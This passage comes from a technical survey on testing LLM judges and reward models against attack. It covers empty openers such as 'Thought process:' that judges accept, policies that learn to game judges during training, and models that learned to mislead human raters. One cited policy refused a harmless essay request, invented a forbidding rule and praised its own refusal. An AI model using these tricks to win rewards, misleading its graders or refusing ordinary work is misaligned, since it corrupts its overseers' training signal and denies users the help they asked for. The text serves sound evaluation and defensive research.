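More rounds of checking didn't always help. In a small trial with ten proofs per setting, the intended and expert grades agreed less with seven or nine rounds than with the best five-round setting. The generated proofs were also somewhat easier to grade than the handmade ones, so a judge tested only on them will look slightly more accurate than it is.

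Training on TROJAN's proofs improved small judges, but mainly when they had the mark scheme. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model's agreement with the assigned grades rose from 0.02 to 0.35 with the mark scheme, but only from 0.06 to 0.07 without it. The model may have become better at comparing a proof with the mark scheme, which wouldn't help much with a new problem without one.

### Empty answers: the verdict should be rejection

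Answers with no content can fool LLM judges, even though they should be the easiest to reject. Zheng and colleagues (2024) showed that "null models", which ignore the question and return meaningless text, could get high scores on several benchmarks where LLM judges compared responses without a verified answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar failure in judges that were given the correct answer.

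Researchers discovered the empty-answer attack when a training run collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The judge compared each response with a reference answer and gave a reward of 1 or 0. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words). On 5,000 new questions, 94% of the trained model's responses were just "Thought Process:". Nearly all the others were similar openers, such as a promise to solve the problem step by step. The judge accepted about 90% of these responses.

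Training would favour an opener that the judge accepts more often than real attempts. Suppose the policy answers 30% of questions correctly when it attempts them, and the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. A real attempt then gives an average reward of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. If the judge accepts a certain opener 67% of the time, writing only that opener gives an average reward of 0.67 without solving the question.

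Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors from systematic ones. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. Random errors mostly weaken the training signal. With the rates above, they shrink the difference in expected reward between a correct and a wrong answer from 1 to 0.8, but correct answers still receive more reward on average. A systematic error depends on some other property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword, so the policy can learn to produce answers with that property. Two judges with the same false-positive rate can therefore have very different effects on training.

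Zhao and colleagues then gave 12 judges ten empty responses to questions from five datasets. The responses were a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, two English openers, and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted one of the openers, "Thought process:", and the highest acceptance rate for any of the ten responses on any dataset.

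| Judge | Mixed subjects | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (AIME) | Highest rate, any response and dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 73.0% | 86.5% | 91.1% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.0% | 90.9% | 82.3% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.9% | 21.1% | 1.5% | 53.6% |
| OpenAI o1 | 3.4% | 34.0% | 1.4% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.5% | 2.6% | 34.4% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.7% | 14.7% | 3.9% | 31.0% |
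| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 160,000 graded answers | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.5% |
| The same, with 20,000 truncated answers added | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% |

This opener almost never fooled Claude 4 Sonnet on the mixed subjects and fooled GPT-4o more often, but on competition maths the order reversed. Claude 4 Sonnet also accepted a blank space as the answer to 57.7% of the questions in MATH, a set of high-school problems, and to none of the mixed-subject questions. An evaluator therefore can't learn much about a judge's resistance to empty answers by testing one phrase on one dataset.

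The figures also give an upper bound on adversarial accuracy. GPT-4o accepted one of the openers on 53.6% of the school maths questions. An attacker who can submit all ten responses to each question fools GPT-4o on at least that share, so its adversarial accuracy against this attacker is at most 46.4%. It could be much lower if different responses work on different questions.

All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones. The test needs almost no labelling, since a colon is never a correct solution, and an evaluator can easily repeat it on a new judge.

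### Why larger judges did worse

Within the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had the lowest false-positive rate, but its verdicts on ordinary answers agreed with human verdicts barely more than chance would predict. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had fairly low false-positive rates and agreed well with human verdicts. The false-positive rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

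Zhao and colleagues suspect that the larger models solve the question themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution, overlooking the response they are supposed to grade. They occasionally saw Claude 4 do this. When they removed the question from the prompt, so that the judge saw only the response and the reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate on school maths fell from 87.6% to zero. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. On a set of open-ended reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and many answers to such questions can't be graded without the question.

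Asking the judge to reason before its verdict and taking the majority of five verdicts had mixed effects. Qwen2.5-72B's average rate fell from 51.4% to 5.3% on mixed subjects but rose from 87.6% to 95.5% on school maths. Qwen2.5-7B's rate on school maths rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. More reasoning doesn't always make a judge safer, so evaluators should test each configuration separately.

### Repair with truncated answers

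To fix the fault, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a solution to each and kept only the first sentence, which typically states a plan but not the solution itself. The researchers labelled all these sentences as wrong answers, added them to an existing set of 160,000 graded answers and trained two Qwen2.5 models, which they called Master-RMs, as judges on the combined set. None of the ten test responses appeared among the added examples.

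The 7-billion-parameter Master-RM accepted none of the ten responses on the three maths datasets, and accepted each at most 2.9% of the time on the other two. Most of the improvement came from training on the original 160,000 answers, which cut the average false-positive rate across all ten responses and five datasets from 12.6% to 1.1%. Adding the truncated answers cut it to 0.1%. They helped most on open-ended reasoning questions, where the judge trained only on the original answers still accepted some responses more than 10% of the time.

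The repair only slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary answers. Agreement with human verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.90 for the 7-billion-parameter Master-RM and 0.91 for the judge trained without truncated answers. But every added example was the start of a solution. Zhao and colleagues point out that a judge might also accept phrases from the end of a solution, such as a claim to have checked the result, but leave this for others to study.

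### What the tests catch and miss

A few deliberately crude judges show how the tests complement each other.

| Crude judge | Reworded correct answers | Planted errors | Empty answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Accepts anything longer than 20 words | Passes, if the answers are long | Fails | Passes |
| Compares only the final number with an answer key | Passes | Misses errors that leave the number unchanged | Passes |
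| Rejects everything | Passes, since no verdict changes | Passes, if only the spoiled copies count | Passes |

The true-positive rate exposes the judge in the last row. So does scoring planted errors in pairs, since this judge gets every original wrong.

Even together, these tests do not cover most of the wrong answers a policy produces. In those answers, the policy tries to solve the problem, goes wrong early and continues fluently to a false conclusion. Planted errors, by contrast, appear in answers that are otherwise correct, and empty answers contain no attempt at a solution. A judge could therefore do well on all the prepared answers and still accept many of the policy's wrong ones. An evaluator can partly test for this by paraphrasing the policy's own wrong answers, since a judge that rejects the original should also reject every faithful paraphrase.

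A perfect score on a fixed list also supports only a narrow claim. Suppose a judge rejects one opener on all 1,000 questions in a random sample. If its true false-positive rate for that opener were 0.3%, the chance of seeing no acceptances would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The evaluator can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.3% for that opener and that kind of question, but the result puts no limit on the rate for other phrases.

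Zhao and colleagues showed that such phrases are easy to find. They searched about 1.5 million short texts for ones whose embeddings were close to those of the openers they already had. GPT-4o accepted one result, "Let's do this step by step", on 50.0% of the school maths questions, almost as often as the opener it resembled. The search didn't use the judge's verdicts. An attacker who does can drop the phrases that fail and vary the ones that work.

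Passing all three tests therefore doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy against an attacker who adapts. Failing one is much more informative, because it gives the attacker a method that already works. These tests should come before any large search for attacks, since a judge that accepts a lone colon as an answer needs fixing before anyone measures its accuracy against a stronger attacker.

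## Searching for accepted wrong answers by selection and training

An attacker who can see the judge's verdicts can search for wrong answers that pass by generating many answers and keeping the ones the judge accepts. With access to the policy's training, the attacker can also make similar answers more common. Developers routinely use the same process to get better answers, without intending to deceive.

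### How a search finds errors without looking for them

Best-of-n selection picks one of n answers from an unchanged policy, so it can multiply the probability of submitting any particular answer by at most n. If the policy writes a flawed solution once in 10,000 attempts, best-of-16 selects it at most 0.16% of the time. Training has no such limit, because each reward changes the policy that writes the next answers.

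A common training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) shows the mechanism. The policy writes a group of answers to each question, often eight. The software gives each answer an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, and the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers, each accepted answer has an advantage of

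√( 7(1 − q) / 8q )

If the policy gives eight wrong answers to a hard question and the judge accepts one, that answer has an advantage of 2.5. On an easy question where the judge accepts six of eight answers, each accepted answer has an advantage of 0.54. The software never checks whether accepted answers are correct, so wrongly accepted answers to hard questions have the strongest influence on training.

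Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used this mechanism to predict which of a judge's errors a policy would exploit first. They studied 14 kinds of answer that contain no real solution, and calculated an "exposure" for each kind before training:

exposure = answers sampled per step × share of answers of this kind × judge's false-positive rate for this kind

Suppose training samples 256 answers per step. If 2% are one kind of wrong answer and the judge accepts 61% of those, the policy receives about 3.1 rewards per step for them. If 0.4% are another kind and the judge accepts 90% of those, it receives about 0.9. The policy should learn to exploit the more common kind first, even though the judge accepts a larger share of the rarer kind.

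The small policy almost never wrote such answers on its own, so Lyu and colleagues planted examples of them in its earlier training data. In 12 of the 36 main runs, the policy then learned to exploit at least one kind of such answer. The kind it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-positive rate in only six. All 12 runs used hard questions, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts.

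In one comparison, clean accuracy was a poor guide to this risk. A judge with 97.9% accuracy on the policy's ordinary answers was exploited in all three runs on hard questions, while the model it was built from, with 93.3% accuracy, was exploited in one of three. The more accurate judge was also more lenient towards two of the planted kinds of answer.

An evaluator therefore needs samples from the policy as well as a list of the judge's weaknesses. But exposure predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, another kind of exploit with a higher false-positive rate later overtook it. Recognisable patterns are also much easier to count than all the ways a solution can go wrong.

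### The history: reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how a reward model fails under search. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then ran best-of-n selection and training against each proxy and scored the results with the large model. With more search, the proxy's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

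They measured the amount of search by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the original one. To calculate it, take the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become, and average this over the new policy's outputs. For best-of-n selection,

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This is 1.8 for n = 16 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that two formulas fitted the true score:

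best-of-n: true score = d(α − βd)

training: true score = d(α − β ln d)

Here α reflects the early gains and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors cancel them. Under best-of-n selection, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000 and confirmed it up to n = 60,000. Using larger proxies generally led to higher true scores.

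Random error accounts for part of this pattern. Suppose the proxy's score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, which follow bell curves with the same variance. An answer that scores 4 points above average is then expected to be only 2 points better than average, because choosing high scores selects for noise as much as for quality. But under this model, average true quality would never fall as the proxy's score rises. Gao and colleagues conclude that the observed fall requires a different kind of noise or some other cause, such as answers that the proxy systematically misjudges.

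Their results also complicate the choice of search budget. Training used much more KL divergence than best-of-n selection for the same improvement, so KL divergence isn't a fair way to compare the two. Penalizing drift from the original policy didn't improve the true score at a given KL divergence, so the penalty worked like stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

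### An answer key that the judge never sees

Zhou repeated the experiment with real answers as the ground truth. As described in the opening section, a model trained on its own verdicts until it accepted 94% of its answers, though only about 20% of them were correct. The method, which Zhou calls a hidden-anchor audit, is simple enough for any evaluator to copy. Software compares each final answer with a known solution that is never shown to the judge or used in training.

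The main experiment used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as both policy and judge. In each of two rounds, it wrote four answers to each of 128 school maths questions and judged them. Zhou then trained it on pairs of answers to the same question, one accepted and one rejected, to make it write more answers like the accepted one. The audit used 1,319 new questions and three runs with different random seeds.

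The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the policy's accuracy follows exactly from the judge's two error rates:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

The false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. Before training, accuracy was 20.9%, the false-positive rate 65.1% and the false-negative rate 3.6%. The gap was therefore 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.51, which matches the difference between the judge's 71.6% acceptance rate and the true accuracy of 20.9%. Training raised the false-positive rate to 90.6% in one of the three runs, and the average gap over all three rose to 0.735.

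The gap can't exceed one minus the accuracy, because no false-positive rate can exceed 100%. This bound holds for any judge, so it isn't evidence for Zhou's explanation. It does give developers an upper limit on how much a policy can mislead the judge.

| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, maths without written reasoning | 21% | 0.79 | 0.74 |
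| Qwen3-8B, maths without written reasoning | 32% | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B, maths with written reasoning | 84% | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 89% | 0.11 | −0.04 |

The gap of 0.74 depends on the model answering without written reasoning. When the same model could write out its reasoning, it got most questions right and the gap shrank to 0.09. The larger gap therefore doesn't predict what would happen to a capable model on school maths. It is more relevant to questions at the edge of a policy's ability. Even with written reasoning from the model, the judge accepted 54% of the remaining wrong answers after training.

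The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were slightly shorter on average than those it accepted before. They were tidily written but contained arithmetic mistakes, so a filter for strange or padded text would not have removed them.

Training didn't always produce this effect. Two of the five runs with a second model, Google's Gemma-3-12B, showed no inflation. In the other three, the judge's acceptance rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points without a significant change in accuracy. If the true chance of the effect is three in five, an evaluator who trains once will miss it 40% of the time, and one who trains three times will miss it about 6% of the time.

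In the best-of-16 programming test described earlier, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and judged them itself. The gap reached 0.588 without any training. When Zhou gave the same 1,920 programs to the larger Qwen3-8B to judge, the gap was 0.378. A small change to the judge's prompt can matter more than the choice of model. A Llama judge had a gap of −0.106 with strict instructions, because it rejected many correct programs, and 0.722 with lenient ones.

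### Whether a rewarded error spreads to new questions

Zhou's policy fooled the judge on questions it hadn't trained on, but some rewarded errors don't carry over to new questions. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two small models in 814 runs to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". On the training questions, the judge used to train a policy accepted that policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points. The policy had mostly memorised the rewarded answer to each training question.

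A likely reason for the contrast is that a confident but careless style of calculation can be used on any maths problem, while a wrong fact can answer only one question. Yue and Vance found that the form of an answer did carry over. When they rewarded long answers, the policy gave long answers to new questions in all eight runs.

An evaluator should therefore measure the false-positive rate on the training questions, where most of the memorised errors would appear, and on new questions, to see whether the problem has spread.

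### Why a panel of judges shares the problem

One defence is to accept an answer only if several different models all agree. Zhou tested this by giving the trained policy's answers to judges not used in its training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, which judged during training | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
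| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three agreeing | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from the run with the smallest effect. Over all three runs, the panel accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers after training.

Zhou's explanation is that every judge without access to the correct answer reacts to how plausible an answer looks. Let s be the plausibility of a wrong answer and qᵢ(s) the chance that judge i accepts it. If every qᵢ rises with s and the judges are otherwise independent, then

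E over s of [ q₁(s) × q₂(s) × q₃(s) ] ≥ E[q₁(s)] × E[q₂(s)] × E[q₃(s)]

The left side is the chance that all three judges accept a wrong answer, and the right side is what that chance would be if their errors were independent. Suppose half of a policy's wrong answers look convincing and half look poor, and each judge accepts 80% of the convincing ones and 20% of the poor ones. Each judge then has a false-positive rate of 50%, so if their errors were independent, the panel would accept 12.5% of wrong answers. The actual rate is half of 0.8³ plus half of 0.2³, or 26%. If training makes every wrong answer look convincing, the rate rises to 0.8³, or 51%.

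The same reasoning applies to a majority vote, and to any other rule under which an extra vote to accept never makes the panel reject. If all the judges are nearly certain to accept an answer, so is the panel. The argument assumes that every judge decides by plausibility, so it can fail if a panel member runs the program or looks up the fact.

Training the policy with the panel as the reward raised the share of its wrong answers that the panel accepted from 41% to 73%, measured on a smaller set of questions. The false-positive rate of Qwen3-14B, which wasn't on the panel, also rose, from 56% to 85%, so the policy had learned to produce wrong answers that judges in general tend to accept.

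Judges on a panel can also wrongly reject the same correct answers. Yue and Vance's judges had to be strict, because lenient ones trained the policy never to say "I don't know". But a majority vote of five strict judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Belgrade for Yugoslavia. The two policies then abstained on 85% and 95% of the former capitals they could name before training. Overall accuracy and abstention rates didn't reveal the loss.

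### Making the judge commit to its own answer

Zhou found it much more effective to require the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and to accept only if the two matched. With only an instruction to recompute the answer and reject it if uncertain, Qwen3-4B still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. The new requirement lowered this false-positive rate to 1.2%, although the judge could see the policy's answer the whole time.

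The judge was able to solve these problems, and its committed answer was correct 97% of the time. When it had an answer in front of it and no obligation to produce its own first, it tended to agree with that answer, an effect known as anchoring. If the judge reaches its own answer independently, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. This gives a limit:

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy on those questions

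The judge solves 93% of the problems correctly, so if it solved each one independently before judging, it should accept at most 7% of wrong answers. It accepted 71.9% when told to recompute the answer, which means it can't have been doing this. An evaluator can run the same check on any judge that is supposed to work out the answer itself.

In a stricter version, the judge solves the problem without seeing the policy's answer, and the software compares their answers. Qwen3-4B then accepted 97% of correct answers and about 1% of wrong ones. When Zhou used this version as the training reward, it accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers across three runs. This prevented the inflation, but the policy's accuracy in maths hardly changed.

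The remedy depends on a judge that can solve the task. On the programming problems, committing to its own solution first made Qwen3-1.7B slightly worse, raising its gap from 0.588 to 0.637, because most of its solutions were wrong. It reduced Qwen3-8B's gap from 0.378 to 0.227, and Qwen3-14B did no better than Qwen3-8B. A judge that accepts only matching answers also rejects every correct answer to a question it gets wrong. The method is therefore weakest when the policy can solve problems that the judge cannot.

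In the school maths test, the judge could solve 93% of the problems and the handicapped policy only about 20%. A developer with such a judge could use its answers as the answer key. Some of the improvement may also come from extra computation, because in the Gemma experiments the judge had up to 2,048 tokens to solve the problem itself but only 256 to grade an answer directly. The comparison also requires a short final answer, since two correct essays or proofs may have almost nothing in common. Zhou leaves open-ended outputs to future work.

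### Whether a better judge resists for longer

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, asked whether a judge's own quality or its lead over the policy determines how badly training corrupts it. Most experiments can't separate the two, because a better judge also has a larger lead. Wang therefore crossed two policies (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) with judges of several sizes and families, for 12 combinations with two to four runs each.

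The task was again school maths, but the policies now wrote out their reasoning. The judges had no reference answers and stayed fixed during training. For each combination, Wang set the cut-off so that the judge accepted 80% of correct answers at the start. The table shows eight combinations. Judge quality is the chance that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.50.

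| Judge | Policy size | Judge quality at the start | False-positive rate at the start | False-positive rate after training | Policy accuracy, start to step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 33% to 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 22% | 54% | 61% to 61% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 33% to 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 33% to 30% |
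| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 33% to 21% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 43% | 99% | 33% to 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 33% to 9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 55% | 99% | 61% to 47% |

The strongest judge, Qwen2.5-7B, ended up accepting about half of all wrong answers, and the others accepted between 76% and 99%. Across the 12 combinations of judge and policy, better judges moved a smaller fraction of the way towards accepting everything (correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). This interval is too narrow because it treats the combinations as independent, although they share judges and policies. Size alone didn't explain the results, as the three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters ended up with very different acceptance rates.

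One wrong answer that Qwen2.5-7B accepted contained an ordinary addition error. In the problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but then wrote that 5 + 8 + 28 = 31 instead of 41. The judge gave this answer a score of 0.82 out of 1.

Wang classified 220 accepted answers that were wrong according to the answer key. Of these, 127 had a wrong plan for solving the problem, 54 had an arithmetic slip, and 28 misread a quantity. None relied on the empty answers described in the previous section.

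A control run replaced the judge's reward with the answer key and left everything else unchanged. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy improved by 5.4 percentage points on new questions, whereas no combination ever improved by more than 4 points on average under the judges' rewards. For this policy, the judge's reward therefore caused the lack of progress. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points with the answer key, which could be chance, so its lack of progress under the judges may be due to the short training.

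Wang's evidence on the judge's lead over the policy is weaker. In one planned comparison, the 0.5B policy faced a judge 6.3 times its size and the 1.5B policy faced a judge 4.9 times its size. Training corrupted the 0.5B policy's judge 3.5 times sooner, although it should have lasted longer if a larger lead protected the judge. A second planned comparison had a result in the same direction. With only 12 combinations, however, Wang couldn't statistically separate the effect of the lead from that of judge quality. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the study provides little evidence about policies that are much more capable than their judges.

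### Larger models and judges that reason

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a policy that was more capable than its judge. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, trained on competition maths, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was kept fixed. The reward rose while the judge's verdicts became less accurate, and the policy's accuracy peaked early and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the answers contained text that posed as the judge or as another participant. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. A deliberately weakened judge failed even sooner.

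Kenton and colleagues then also trained the same model as a critic, which argued to the judge that each answer was wrong. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the policy's peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when an answer key supplied the reward. In early trials, the critic also exploited the judge, winning almost every time by writing at great length, until the researchers limited its word count.

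Another possible defence is to have the judge reason before it scores. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on general requests, such as essays, that have no answer key. The gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9, some with written reasoning and some without, then trained policies against those judges.

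Judges with and without reasoning looked about equally good on ordinary outputs. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning had an agreement of 87.8 with the gold standard, on a scale where 100 is perfect, and a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning had 85.9. But every policy trained against a judge without reasoning eventually got high scores from that judge and low ones from the gold standard. Larger judges only delayed this. Policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges got high scores from both their judge and the gold standard.

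By reading the outputs, Liu and colleagues found that the Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge had stopped doing what users asked. The result would otherwise have looked like a success. When asked for a harmless essay on personal habits, the policy refused, invented a rule that forbade such essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. The gold-standard judge gave this output 9 out of 9. All of the more than 100 outputs they inspected used the same strategy, so the gold standard was no longer a valid ground truth for this policy.

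The rules against manipulative outputs in the judge's original prompt didn't stop this strategy, and neither did further changes aimed specifically at it. The strategy also worked on a different judge and benchmark. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares pairs of responses, the policy beat the baseline model about 90% of the time and ranked above several much stronger models.

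The reasoning judges had learned partly by imitating the gold standard's written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues left out this step, the policies fooled the training judge but not the gold standard. They take this as evidence that access to the gold standard's reasoning makes a judge more effective. But it is also possible that the judges copied the gold standard's weaknesses, so policies that fooled the small judge also fooled the large one. In either case, agreement with a stronger model can't show that a judge holds up when policies are trained against it, unless someone also checks the outputs by other means.

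### People as judges

The best-known experiment on human judges, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. The rewards were automatic stand-ins for human approval. For the stories, the experiment used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and one on general user preferences. For the programs, the reward was passing the two easiest software tests, because people checking code tended to try only a few simple cases.

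They then paid 35 people to judge the story answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes for each story answer and ten for each program, earned more for correct verdicts, and didn't know which model had written what. The table gives their false-positive rates on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | False-positive rate before training | False-positive rate after training |
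|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. On the story questions, they learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Their wrong programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the errors people usually look for.

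Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later tried to replicate the training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the original software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained, and that the reward models were never given the stories. As a result, the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly and the reward model couldn't check its answers, which left persuasion as the main way to get a higher reward.

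Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer policy and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the misleading pattern disappeared. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer policy, accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The missing text therefore explains the failure to learn, but changing the model or prompt may also have helped remove the misleading pattern.

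*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply in which Wen and colleagues defend their design. They say that training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that they withheld the stories from the reward model on purpose because people with little time can't check a long text either. But their original paper presented the set-up as standard practice and didn't mention these restrictions.

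Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the tests with people. They also found that the problem description was cut off in roughly 30% of cases in the programming task, but doubt that this explains most of the effect there. The human false-positive rates still show that people under time pressure accepted more wrong answers after this training, but those rates are weak evidence that ordinary training with complete inputs would have the same effect.

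## Checking the attack and reporting the number

Measured adversarial accuracy is only an upper bound, so a high score can mean either that the judge is good or that the attack is weak. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) provide a checklist for distinguishing these cases in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They wrote it for image classifiers after other researchers had quickly broken most published defences, but much of it applies to judges. They warn that a completely ineffective defence could still pass every item.

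### A stronger attacker must not do worse

Gilmer and colleagues use the term hardness inversion for a result in which a defence appears more robust against a strictly more powerful attacker. The defence can't actually be more robust against the best possible version of that attacker, because the more powerful attacker can always copy the weaker one. Suppose a judge has 80% accuracy against an attacker who never sees its scores and 85% against one who does. The attacker with the scores could have ignored them and done better, so the evaluator's search for attacks must be faulty.

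*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) describes an extreme case in which a defence's published accuracy on a set of spoken commands rose as the attack got stronger. The defence, SABRE, was accepted at a leading security conference. It processes each input before a neural network classifies it.

| Attack | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 83.57% |
| One step | 91.21% |
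| Seven steps | 95.40% |
| Twenty steps | 95.68% |

Carlini traced the problem to the evaluation code, which replaced the gradient the attack needed with a much less useful estimate. Correcting one line reduced robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%. The developers released three revised versions, and a similarly small change to the attack undermined each of them.

A judge's accuracy must not rise as the attacker makes more tries, provided the attacker keeps every success. This rule doesn't apply to best-of-n selection, where a larger n may add a correct answer that the judge scores above all the wrong ones.

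An evaluator with several attacks should combine them question by question. If two attacks each succeed on a different 10 of 100 questions, accuracy is 90% under either attack alone. An attacker who can try both reduces it to 80%, but uses both budgets.

Carlini and colleagues also recommend doubling the number of search steps to see whether the success rate changes. If an attack samples answers, its success rate may never level off, because more sampling keeps finding rare errors. In that case, the evaluator should report that accuracy was still falling when the search budget ran out.

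### Fitting the attack to the judge

The evaluator has to ask why this judge might resist an existing attack and adapt it accordingly, because the attack's designers tuned its default settings against other systems. For example, persuasive wording has little effect on a judge that commits to its own answer before comparing it with the submitted one. A better attack is to find questions that the judge gets wrong and submit its wrong answers. The attacks should also differ from any used to train the judge and from each other, since ten rewordings of the same note to the judge are little better than one.

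In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) propose testing an attack's strength directly by planting a weakness in a classifier and checking whether the attack finds it. They replace only the classifier's last layer, training a new one for each test picture to separate slightly altered copies from copies altered as much as the limit allows. The more heavily altered copies are then adversarial examples by construction, so a competent attack should find one. They also try as many random changes as the attack tries, since a weakness that random search finds easily would be a poor test.

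The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of the 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues showed that stronger attacks broke the other two.

An evaluator can adapt the idea to a judge by wrapping the judge in software that also accepts any wrong answer with some harmless property, such as a particular turn of phrase. If 5% of the attacker's wrong answers to each question have the property, 50 independent tries should include at least one such answer on 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%, of the questions. A much lower figure suggests a fault in the sampling or record-keeping. An attack that learns from the judge's verdicts should do better than random sampling, so testing it requires a rarer property. Passing the test shows only that the attack can find weaknesses that are about as hard to find as the planted one.

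### Wrong answers that were mostly right

An attack also fails if its supposedly wrong answers are correct. Reddy and Karmakar (2026) report such a failure in detail in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*. They asked two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, to score short Python programs without running them. They used unit tests as the ground truth and fixed their criteria for success before the experiment.

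In one attack, a language model was told to write code that was subtly wrong but would impress the judge. The code scored 0.839 out of 1 on the unit tests, about the same as honest attempts. The weaker judge's scores for it averaged 0.209 below its true quality. Without the unit tests, an evaluator could easily have read those low scores as resistance to deception, but the judge had hardly faced any. Reddy and Karmakar therefore declared this test of the judge invalid.

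The mistake can also make a judge look worse than it is. Suppose 80 of 100 "wrong" programs are actually correct, and the judge accepts 75 of those 80 and 5 of the other 20. An evaluator who trusts the attacker's instructions records a false-positive rate of 80 out of 100, or 80%. The real rate is 5 out of 20, or 25%.

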